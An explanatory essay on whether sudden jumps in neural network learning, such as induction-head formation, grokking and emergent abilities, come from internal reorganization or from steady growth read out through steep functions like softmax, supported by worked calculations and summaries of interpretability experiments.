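# Thresholds inside neural networks, and whether sudden learning is reorganization or gradual progress

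## The dispute over sudden learning, and why thresholds inside the model complicate it

Neural networks sometimes fail at a task for a long stretch of training and then learn it within a small fraction of the run. Researchers have explained these jumps in two ways. One explanation is that the network reorganized internally at that moment. The other is that it had been improving all along, but a threshold in the scoring method hid the progress until late. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. If an ability grows steadily inside a model, researchers could in principle detect that growth before the ability shows up in tests, but it is harder to see what would warn them of a sudden reorganization.

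### Networks, training and attention

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, which multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable numbers called weights. In one training step, a program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs were. To lower the loss, it then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

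Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It gives each possible next token a number, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, in units called nats.

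Softmax is also used deeper in the transformer, in the attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. An attention head gives each pair of positions an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. A head attends to a position when that position has a large weight. The attention heads are followed by the MLP, a block of simple units that often apply the ReLU function, which returns zero for any negative input and the input itself for any positive one. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

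### The induction head and grokking

Two examples of sudden learning recur in the debate. The first, the formation of induction heads, comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes B a more likely continuation. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At each position, a copy head attends to the previous token and records it there. The induction head then attends to the position whose record matches the current token and raises the logit of the token at that position.

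The team, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. The gap stayed under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and hardly changed afterwards. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models covers perhaps 1 to 2 percent of training, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump there. One-layer transformers, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change until the team altered their architecture so that one layer was enough. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gain. For large models, the evidence is correlational and comes from as few as 15 snapshots of a training run.

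Grokking, the other example, is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in networks that learned small algebraic tasks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer simple enough to analyze in detail. Its task was to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, while its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

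### Two readings of a jump

*Reorganization* is the claim that a new internal mechanism forms or takes over when behaviour changes. *Thresholded readout* is the claim that a quantity grew steadily, and the change looked abrupt only because a steep function was applied to that quantity.

Writers tend to treat reorganization and gradual progress as alternatives. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) presents grokking as "an internal reorganization event, not gradual refinement", whereas Nanda and colleagues concluded that a circuit grew gradually, with no sudden shift. Yet the same passage in the 2025 paper also describes internal circuits that form little by little until they cross a "stability threshold", after which generalization jumps. A defender of thresholded readout could accept that description as it stands. At least in this case, the two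 sides seem to disagree more about what to call the process than about what happened.

### The argument from metrics

Much of the case for thresholded readout comes from work on model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gathered dozens of cases. On one set of arithmetic problems, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the weights and other trainable numbers), where the score rose sharply. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a test requiring an exactly correct answer can make many small gains look like one large one, and on six tasks they found that the cross-entropy loss improved at sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they thought this was "at best an incomplete explanation", because classification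 tasks, which don't require a long answer, showed jumps too.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the sceptical point into a general explanation. Suppose that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with model size. A test that accepts an answer only if all k of its tokens are right will report a score of about pᵏ. (This treats errors as independent, which they acknowledged is false and used as an approximation.) With ten steps that must all succeed, equal gains per step give very unequal gains in the score:

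| Success per step | All ten steps right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Improving from 0.50 to 0.65 removes one and a half errors per answer, the same as improving from 0.80 to 0.95. But on a test of a hundred questions, the earlier improvement would be hard to distinguish from no change, while the later one would look as if the model had gained a new ability.

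To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, and scored the same outputs in two ways. As models grew, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly, but token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, insert or delete to reach the right answer, improved smoothly. When they enlarged the test set, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, so accuracy had looked flat before that rise partly because the tests were too small for rare successes to show up.

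They also went through BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, and found that exact string match and a multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so even a task with a single step can have a cutoff in its scoring. This is their answer to the objection about classification. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps vanished when they replaced that grade with the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option. They also created a jump through scoring alone, using a family of image-compressing networks. The networks reconstructed pictures with steadily smaller error as they grew, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score counted only pictures whose error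 fell below a chosen cutoff.

The claim is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues held the task and the models' outputs fixed and varied the metric, and they wrote that they were not denying that language models can have emergent abilities. Re-scoring an output also doesn't show how the network produced it. They compared finished models of different sizes, whereas the induction head and grokking concern one network over time, but the same mathematics applies to both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. If a score s(C) rises continuously with training compute or scale C, and a benchmark reports 1 when s(C) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, the reported result jumps where s crosses τ, however smooth s is.

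Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, illustrated the argument in his Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows continuously with practice, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises steeply. Barak did not conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks, particularly reasoning tasks, also require every step to be right, and a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Often nobody knows how to split such a task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it, so even with a perfect forecast of the loss, people might not be able to tell which tasks the next model will manage. Jason Wei made a related reply to the sceptics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, pointing out that someone who asks for 15 + 23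 wants 38 and has no use for partial credit.

These replies support the importance of the jump, but they don't rule out thresholded readout as its explanation. They do show that the steepness can come from something other than the choice of metric. In the GPT-3 experiment, it came from the metric, and the examiner could have chosen a gentler one. When a task requires getting every one of several steps right, the steepness comes from the task. And if a network carries out those steps internally, with each component working on the output of the one before, the steepness comes from the network.

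### Steep functions between the layers

Some jumps remain after a change of metric. Wei gave the example of transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the cross-entropy loss has a large kink as models grow. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined jumps during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from the whole of training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string, they tracked the probability of the correct next token, a continuous measure with no pass mark. It stayed very small, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Running the earlier snapshot with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads taken from the later one was alone enough to recover most of the gain.

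So the change that mattered was inside the model, which seems to support reorganization. But both quantities in the experiment are outputs of a softmax. For the probability, if d is the margin by which the correct token's logit exceeds that of a single rival, then p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). As d rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, p takes the values 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. A continuous metric can therefore be steep too, since a margin that grows at a constant rate gives a probability that starts flat, rises quickly through the middle and levels off.

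The attention patterns raise the same difficulty one stage further inside the model. They consist of attention weights, which the transplant experiment compares at two moments. The experiment shows that the weights differ and that the difference matters for behaviour, but not whether the underlying scores had been climbing for thousands of steps.

The softmax at the output cannot explain every sudden jump, though. Over the same five margins, the cross-entropy loss is 4.02, 2.13, 0.69, 0.13 and 0.02. It drops fastest at the beginning, so a steadily growing margin would not produce a long flat loss followed by a sudden fall. Olsson and colleagues measured their jump in nats of loss, so if something was growing steadily beneath it, a steep function before the logits must have made that growth look sudden.

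An *internal switch* is a component inside a model that goes from nearly off to nearly on over a small range of its input. Every transformer has components that could act as one. In the equations that Nanda and colleagues give for their one-layer network, the attention scores go through a softmax, the weighted sum of what the heads pass on goes through a ReLU, and a final matrix then produces the logits. Both the softmax and the ReLU can act as internal switches.

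An internal switch, unlike a metric, is part of the network's mechanism. Replacing accuracy with edit distance leaves the network and its outputs unchanged, while replacing the softmax in an attention head with a linear function produces a different network that computes something else. The switch is also a readout of whatever lies upstream of it, just as accuracy is a readout of the success rate per step. But because the gradient passes through the switch during training, the switch may affect the growth that it reads out, which exact match cannot do because it is applied to a finished output.

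Suppose an induction head's attention score for the right position rises by the same amount at every training step, while the competing scores stay constant. For a long time, the attention weight on that position is close to zero, and the later layers receive almost nothing from it. Then the weight climbs close to one over a fairly short stretch of training. A researcher who records the scores will correctly report thresholded readout. Another researcher, who records what the later layers receive in the same run, will correctly report reorganization, defined as a mechanism taking over at the moment behaviour changes.

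The 2023 argument did not need to deal with this, because its threshold was in the scoring. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but point out that others appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations. They recommend using continuous metrics to check whether a reported transition is robust, and they call it an open question which transitions in behaviour reflect genuine changes of mechanism. Their check can remove a cutoff in the scoring, but it leaves every softmax and ReLU in the network in place, so a jump that passes it may still come from a score that grows steadily inside the network.

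## How softmax attention turns a growing score into a switch

The softmax inside an attention head can make steady growth in a score look abrupt, but a short calculation shows that the effect is weaker than the word "switch" suggests.

### A score that grows at a constant rate

The calculation is only an illustration. It treats softmax as a fixed function from scores to weights, assumes the score grows at a constant rate, and leaves out the effect of softmax on the gradient.

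Suppose that one position has the score s and N other positions have the score 0. (Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so any other common value would do as well.) The attention weight on the first position is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

Dividing a by 1 − a gives eˢ/N, and taking logarithms gives

ln(a / (1 − a)) = s − ln N

The left side is the log-odds of the weight. It rises linearly with the score, while the weight follows an S-shaped curve. The weight is 50 percent when the log-odds are zero, so the curve's midpoint is at s = ln N. The weight is 10 percent at s = ln N − ln 9 and 90 percent at s = ln N + ln 9. The distance between them is 2 ln 9, or about 4.39, regardless of N.

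Suppose N is 999 and the score starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 at each training step. The weight starts at 0.1 percent, passes 10 percent at about step 471, and reaches 90 percent at about step 910. With a million positions instead of a thousand, it passes 10 percent at about step 1,162 and 90 percent at about step 1,601. The weight takes more than twice as long to reach 10 percent, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent still takes about 439 steps.

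Softmax turns steady growth in a score into a delayed, S-shaped rise in attention. With a thousand positions, though, the rise lasts nearly as long as the wait before it. The head would have to attend over about 10²⁰ positions for the rise to last only a tenth as long as the wait. Softmax alone therefore can't turn a steadily growing score into a long plateau followed by a comparatively short jump.

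Some well-known jumps are not short in this sense. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the gain from context appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the rise lasted about as long as the wait. It looks sudden because training went on much longer afterwards. The same holds for Pythia, where induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). The shape of these curves neither shows nor rules out that the scores grew steadily.

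### Temperature, context length and a second head

The temperature of a softmax, τ, divides every score before the exponential. The midpoint is then τ ln N and the width is 4.39τ. In the example with a thousand positions, halving the temperature moves the rise earlier, to between steps 235 and 455. The wait and the rise both take half as many steps, so the curve has the same shape on a compressed time axis.

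A longer context lengthens the wait before attention rises, but not the rise itself. Each tenfold increase in the number of positions adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the score the head needs, which takes another 230 steps in the example. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 positions would therefore make the wait about 1.5 times as long. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect in *The emergence of sparse attention*, where they trained small two-layer transformers on a task in which the answer depends on one relevant token in a long sequence. The length of the initial plateau grew roughly as the 0.8 power of the sequence length, so a tenfold longer sequence would make the plateau about 6.3 times as long. A score that grew at the same constant rate in every context could not produce this, so longer sequences must have slowed the score's growth as well as raising the score the head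 needed.

A second head that depends on the first would make the rise sharper. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied a small attention-only network that had to label an item by finding a similar item earlier in the context, a task that requires an induction head. In the paper's simplified model of that circuit, the second head's score is a learned parameter multiplied by the first head's attention weight, because the second head can only match what the first has recorded. The last column below uses that form in the present calculation, with 999 competing positions for each head and both parameters growing by 0.01 a step.

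| Step | One head, 1,000 positions | One head, 1,000,000 positions | Second of two heads, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 5.2% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 600 | 28.8% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 800 | 74.9% | 0.3% | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 2.2% | 93.5% |
| 1,200 | 99.4% | 14.0% | 99.3% |

The second head's weight passes 10 percent at about step 745 and 90 percent at about step 968. The rise takes 223 steps, about 30 percent as long as the wait before it, compared with 93 percent for a single head. Reddy attributes the abrupt formation of induction heads to nesting of this kind, with the softmax of the final classifier as a third layer. In his simulation, however, the parameters did not grow at a constant rate. The classifier's parameter rose slowly at first, and then both attention parameters rose quickly, so nesting was not the only source of the jump.

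The altered architecture that let one-layer models acquire the ability in Olsson and colleagues' study also bears on the dependence between the heads. According to Barez and colleagues, the team built the previous-token head's contribution directly into the attention computation, so the induction head could form without that head developing first. In models with more than one layer, the transition then came earlier. Fixing the first head's weight at 1 in the calculation also makes the transition earlier, with the second head reaching 10 percent at step 471 instead of 745. The calculation also predicts a longer rise, 439 steps instead of 223, and comparing the two durations would be a more demanding test of nesting.

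### Attention patterns in Pythia

The Pythia experiment by Baherwani and colleagues offers a way to apply this arithmetic to trained language models. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs from different random starting weights at each size. Each task had a single prompt. In the copying task, the prompt was the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the right continuation was 9. The other tasks were to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient.

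They defined the *point of emergence* as the first training step at which the correct token is the model's most likely output. Since they only had snapshots, they estimated it as the midpoint between the first successful snapshot and the one before. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to copy by the end of training, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though runs of the same size differed widely. Within a single run, different prompts for the same task could succeed at different times, so the team used single prompts. This variation is also a reason to distrust smooth curves of average accuracy, since averaging over many separate jumps gives a gradual slope.

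To choose the heads for the transplant, they took the last snapshot before emergence and replaced one head's attention pattern at a time with its later pattern. They left out heads that had changed only by putting more weight on the prompt's first token, as heads often do when there is nothing useful to attend to. They ranked the rest by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token, and kept the top 16. Replacing more of these heads' patterns together raised the probability further. For copying, the top heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied, and copying required both. The selection was fairly consistent, with two different copying prompts in the largest model sharing on average six of their 16 heads, well above chance.

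With 1,000 steps between most snapshots, the experiment cannot distinguish a jump from a steep rise. In the example with a thousand positions, the weight would rise from 0.1 percent in one snapshot to 95.7 percent in the next. Moving the later pattern into the earlier snapshot would restore the ability, just as it would if the weight had jumped in a single step.

The patterns do, however, limit how much steady growth could have gone unnoticed before the earlier snapshot. In the copying run that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate, the two heads went from roughly uniform attention to clear patterns between neighbouring snapshots. A score can grow substantially with little visible effect on softmax attention only when many tokens compete, and this prompt had only about twenty. Uniform attention would put 5 percent on each token. A score of 1 would raise that to 12.5 percent and a score of 2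 to 28 percent, while 90 percent requires a score of about 5.1. If attention was close to uniform at the earlier snapshot, most of the growth must have happened within the following 1,000 steps.

Timing also makes steady growth from the start of training, read out through a threshold, a poor explanation for an ability that appears late and between two snapshots. If a score grew at a constant rate from the start and its weight reached 50 percent at step 50,000, then with twenty tokens the weight would take about 75,000 steps to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That rise would be visible across some 75 snapshots. The score could still have grown steadily over several hundred steps, but only if its growth began late, and that late start would itself need explaining.

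Baherwani and colleagues measured more frequently in separate runs of models with 160 million parameters. They tested for new abilities every ten steps, often enough to measure a 439-step rise more than forty times. They used those tests to compare when abilities appeared after different kinds of preliminary training, not to track attention scores.

They also trained a one-layer transformer on a synthetic task where the right attention pattern is known in advance. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, with each drop corresponding to one output bit. They closely examined one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Entropy measures how evenly a head's attention is spread, and during those steps it fell sharply in two heads as their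 attention concentrated on the three relevant bits.

This case is hard to explain with a steadily growing score. When a head chooses one position out of 16, its weight passes 10 percent at a score of 0.5 and needs another 4.4 to reach 90 percent. With steady growth, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would therefore take more than eight times as long as the wait before it. The comparison is rough because the actual heads need to find three bits between them, but the observed change took place within 500 steps after a wait of 2,500, so the growth of the scores must have sped up.

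Baherwani and colleagues then added a constant bonus to the correct positions' scores before the softmax. With the bonus, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. On a harder version, in which each output depends on eight bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but converged in under 1,000 with it. This is strong evidence that finding the attention pattern was the bottleneck. It doesn't show how the scores would have grown without help, because any explanation in which the network is slow to find the pattern predicts the same result.

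### Recording scores as well as weights

The most direct evidence would be a record of the same head's scores and weights throughout training, but the usual measures of head formation are based on the weights. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measures "induction strength" as the attention weight on the correct label minus the weight on the incorrect one, and Reddy also uses weights to measure attention between items and labels. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training data behind particular heads, defines a head's formation window as the period when its average weight on the right positions climbs steeply from its baseline to 0.4 or 0.5. In the example with a thousand positions, the score would complete more than half of the rise needed for a 90 percent weight before any such climb became visible, and the window could exclude the training data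 responsible for that part of the rise.

Zucchet and colleagues track both the score gap and the attention weight, though in a toy model whose scores are free parameters instead of being computed from the tokens. The weight depends on the gap through the same formula as above, with N equal to the sequence length minus one. The gap's growth rate starts at zero and then increases, and the gap keeps rising slowly after the weight is already close to 1. So the softmax in this model is applied to a gap that already grows nonlinearly, for reasons related to the gradient.

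The log-odds of an attention weight a, ln(a / (1 − a)), always equal the score of that position minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. Anyone who has a language model's attention weights at successive training snapshots can plot these log-odds against training time, unless the weights are so close to 0 or 1 that rounding has destroyed the information. A straight line through the apparent jump would favour thresholded readout, while a sharp bend would mean that the change happened in the scores before softmax acted on them.

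### Other functions in place of softmax

One can also replace the softmax and see whether the sudden change disappears. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) made this comparison on a simple task in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*. The input is a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is minus the product of two of them, whose positions the network has to discover. Neither number alone carries any information about the label. The network has two attention heads, and a fixed output rule multiplies their outputs and flips the sign. A perfect solution therefore puts each head's full weight on a different one of the two positions.

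They trained it with softmax attention, with linear attention, and with attention based on the error function (erf), which is S-shaped but treats each position separately. They ran each version 50 times at each of two learning rates, which set how far the weights move in one update. At the higher rate, about 80,000, the softmax heads settled on the right positions within the first few passes through the data in almost all runs. Linear attention converged in about half of the runs and took much longer. With erf attention, the error stayed near 0.9 in most runs, barely below the 1.0 that a network would get by always answering zero. At the lower rate of 2, the softmax heads specialized gradually, and the other two versions still failed to converge in more than half of the runs.

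Han and Ghoshdastidar conclude that softmax is necessary for fast and reliable learning here. That is a strong claim to base on a comparison at two learning rates, one of which they had derived for softmax. Baherwani and colleagues tested a different alternative on the closely related 16-bit task and got the opposite ranking. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with a fixed learned mixing of positions, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer. For larger models, *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports sparser attention with softmax than with a sigmoid in two matched language models of 7 billion parameters. It compares finished attention patterns, which leaves open how quickly either pattern formed.

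The experiment's most useful evidence about suddenness comes from comparing its two sets of softmax runs. Both used the same function and task, but the heads specialized almost immediately in one set and gradually in the other. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, with a large enough learning rate and enough dimensions for encoding positions, a single update can move nearly all of a head's weight onto its target. That update has to carry the score across the whole range in which softmax switches on. With small updates, the score crosses this range over many steps, and the weight passes through intermediate values.

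## When the switch changes how fast the score grows

So far we have assumed that the attention score grows at a constant rate. In training, though, the gradient that changes the score passes through the softmax. While the softmax is nearly flat, a small change in the score hardly changes the output, so the gradient is small and the score grows slowly. As the head begins to switch on, the softmax gets steeper and the score grows faster. This is an example of *feedback*, in which a component's output changes the gradient that trains that component or its partners. Feedback can produce a long plateau followed by a short drop, which a constant rate could not.

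### One softmax, two losses

Take the same head as before, with score s on one position and 0 on N = 999 others:

a = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

The slope of a with respect to s is a(1 − a). It is about 0.001 at the start, where a is 0.001, and 0.25 when a is one half.

Suppose the score s follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, so that ds/dt equals minus the slope of the loss with respect to s, with time in arbitrary units. This model is only illustrative because it treats the score as a free parameter, while a transformer computes its scores from weights and tokens.

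Suppose first that the loss is −ln a, as it would be if the attention weight were itself the probability of the right answer. The slope of −ln a with respect to a is −1/a. Multiplying by the slope of the softmax cancels the small factor a and leaves ds/dt = 1 − a. The score grows at almost full speed from the start, and integrating gives

t = s + (eˢ − 1)/N

Now let the loss be 1 − a. Nothing cancels, so ds/dt = a(1 − a), and

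t = 2s + (eˢ − 1)/N + N(1 − e⁻ˢ)

The table sets both results beside the earlier example, where the score grew by 0.01 at each step.

| | Constant rate | Loss −ln a | Loss 1 − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the weight is 10% | 471 | 4.8 | 999.5 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 439 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| Rise as a share of the wait | 93% | 276% | 2.7% |

All three columns use the same softmax and starting point. With the loss −ln a, the rise lasts longer than the wait, while with 1 − a, the rise looks like a jump. So the shape of the softmax alone does not determine whether learning looks sudden.

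During the wait in the last column, the weight is roughly one divided by the time remaining until t = 1,000. It has only doubled by the halfway point, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and is still about 1 percent at t = 900. This growth is faster than exponential, and it stops only because the factor 1 − a shrinks as the weight approaches one.

The number of positions, N, changes the wait but not the rise, which takes 26.6 units for any N. With the loss 1 − a, the wait is nearly proportional to N, whereas with a constant rate or the loss −ln a it grows only with the logarithm of N. Zucchet and colleagues measured a power of 0.8, which is much closer to proportional than to logarithmic growth.

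Language models train on cross-entropy, which takes the logarithm of the probability at the output, not of the attention weight of a head inside the network. If a head adds c·a to the correct token's logit, and the model gives that token probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to a is −c(1 − p). This slope stays finite as a goes to zero, so it cannot cancel the small slope of the softmax. For a head inside a network, 1 − a is therefore usually a better guide than −ln a, at least while c stays fixed.

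Several of the experiments below used the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. This offsets part of the slowdown, so the ratio of 2.7 percent is not a prediction for real training runs.

With the loss 1 − a, the score takes about 1,000 units of time to rise from 0 to 4.7, and then 27 units to rise by another 4.4. Thresholded readout requires steady growth, so it is false here. But nothing new starts at t = 1,000, since the same equation governs the score throughout. A plot of the weight's log-odds would bend sharply at the jump, correctly showing that the score sped up. The bend does not rule out a role for the softmax, because the slope of the softmax made the score speed up.

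### Components that multiply

Feedback does not require a softmax. It also arises when a network has to learn several quantities that it multiplies together. Suppose the target is 1, the model's output is the product of k components, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for each component then contains the product of all the others, so no component can learn quickly while the others are small. If all k components start at 0.01, each of them, u, follows

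du/dt = uᵏ⁻¹(1 − uᵏ)

With one component the gradient is strong immediately, but with more components it starts out weak:

| Components to learn | Time until the product is 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |

Adding components lengthens the wait almost a thousandfold but hardly changes the rise. In the last row, each component is still only 0.1 at t = 90, so their product is 0.001. The components speed up near the end, and multiplying them makes the output change even more steeply.

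The same thing happens with vectors. Suppose a model has to learn a 100-by-100 matrix of rank one, which is a column vector times a row vector. The model adjusts two vectors of its own, which start in random directions. At first, the parts of those vectors that point in irrelevant directions shrink, and the loss falls a little. The loss then levels off because the correct parts are still small. As the correct parts grow, each strengthens the gradient on the other, and the loss falls quickly. Learning slows as the vectors approach their targets.

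The plateau disappears for a matrix of full rank, which needs 100 such pairs of vectors. A random unit vector in 100 dimensions overlaps with any given direction by only about 0.1, so a single pair starts with a weak signal. With 100 vectors, the overlaps combine to about 1 (the square root of 100 × 0.1²), and every part of the target produces a strong gradient from the start. The model also learns different parts at different times, which makes any drop less sharp. Multiplication therefore leads to sudden learning only if the random starting weights contain little of the solution.

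*What needs to go right for an induction head?* extends this kind of model to three vectors. When all three are zero, the model is at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving a small distance ε in a good direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³, compared with ε² for two vectors. With ε = 0.01, the third vector makes the improvement a hundred times smaller. When the researchers held one vector at its final value during training, the plateau became shorter but the drop remained. When they held two at their final values, the loss fell exponentially from the start.

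Nested softmaxes multiply gradients in a similar way. In Reddy's simplified induction circuit, the first head's weight a₁ scales the second head's score. If the loss is 1 − a₂, where a₂ is the second head's weight, the gradient on the second head's parameter is a₁a₂(1 − a₂). With 999 competing positions for each head, this gradient starts at about one in a million and reaches 0.125 when both weights are one half, an increase of more than a hundred thousand times. The gradient on the first head's parameter has the slopes of both softmaxes and the second head's parameter as factors, so neither head can make much progress alone.

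Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, describe what Reddy found in terms of the loss landscape, the loss as a function of the parameters. Training starts slowly near a saddle point. One path leads to a poor solution, in which the model picks a random label from the context. The path to the full solution crosses a region of shallow gradients and then a "cliff". Growing gradients and a surface that gets steeper along the path are two descriptions of the same feedback.

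### Training an induction head with parts of it fixed

Researchers can test this account in a real transformer by supplying one component ready-made and checking whether the others still learn suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* calls this clamping. Its network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. It received two images, each followed by a label, and had to give the label for a third image that matched one of them. Labels changed at random between examples, so the network could not memorize them.

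The loss stayed for a long time at about 0.69, the value for guessing between the two labels in the context, and then dropped almost to zero. The researchers repeated the training with various parts of the induction circuit clamped to perfect behaviour:

| Clamped from the start | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar to the unclamped curve |
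| Everything the first layer contributes to the circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Close to exponential |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth exponential |

They concluded that three parts interact to produce the drop: the first layer's record of the previous token, the matching of the third image to that record, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had mostly emphasized the first two. The copying part learns smoothly by itself, but in the full network its learning is delayed until a head attends to the right label, because before then copying whatever the head attends to is no better than guessing.

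Data can delay the drop by making a single part harder to learn. Adding image classes slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

The researchers also varied the strength of the clamp. They fixed one second-layer head's attention to the two labels and left the other heads free. At full strength, all of the clamped head's attention went to the correct label. At a strength of 0.4, 70 percent went to the correct label and 30 percent to the wrong one. The loss fell exponentially at full strength. This exponential fall slowed as the researchers reduced the strength, and at zero the loss returned to its usual plateau and drop.

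The multiplicative model predicts the slow exponentials. If one of two components is fixed at σ, the other approaches its final value at a rate of σ². At σ = 0.4 that takes about six times as long as at σ = 1, but there is no plateau because the gradient is nonzero from the start. At σ = 0 the clamped head is useless, and the network learns through its other heads, so the plateau and drop there come from different heads than the exponential at σ = 1. The experiment shows that smooth and sudden learning can be two ends of a continuous range, but not that a single circuit moves from one to the other.

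Setting the strength to −1, which put all attention on the wrong label, produced an exponential curve again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. So the copying part needs a reliable signal to learn smoothly, even if that signal points to the wrong label.

Clamping can also give a different result from a *progress measure*, a continuous quantity computed from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. To measure copying, the researchers took snapshots from an ordinary training run, gave the head perfect attention in each one, and calculated the loss. This measure changed suddenly, but copying improved smoothly when they clamped the head to perfect attention throughout training.

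Both results are correct. Copying improved suddenly in the ordinary run because its gradient depended on another component that was still being learned, not because copying is inherently learned in a jump. Finding a sudden change in an upstream quantity is therefore not enough to identify the source of the suddenness.

### Three parameters out of nineteen

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used a simpler transformer, with two attention layers and a linear output, to work out how the parts of an induction head start each other. The task was again to find a label in the context. They proved that if all weights start at zero and training uses the whole data distribution, 19 numbers describe the weights at every moment, whatever the size of the model.

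In their experiments, only three of these numbers became large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it. The second makes the final item, whose label the network has to predict, attend to the label of the matching item. The third passes that label to the output. When they fixed the other 16 at zero, the loss curve stayed much the same, though the drop came slightly earlier. So, at least in this model, the drop did not depend on another structure forming or breaking down first.

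If the output were just the product of three numbers that all start at exactly zero, none of them would ever receive a gradient. Softmax prevents this because a head whose scores are all zero still spreads its attention evenly and passes on the average of its inputs, which includes a weak signal from the right label. The output parameter can use that average to lower the loss slightly, so it grows first. Its gradient is inversely proportional to the number of item-label pairs in the context.

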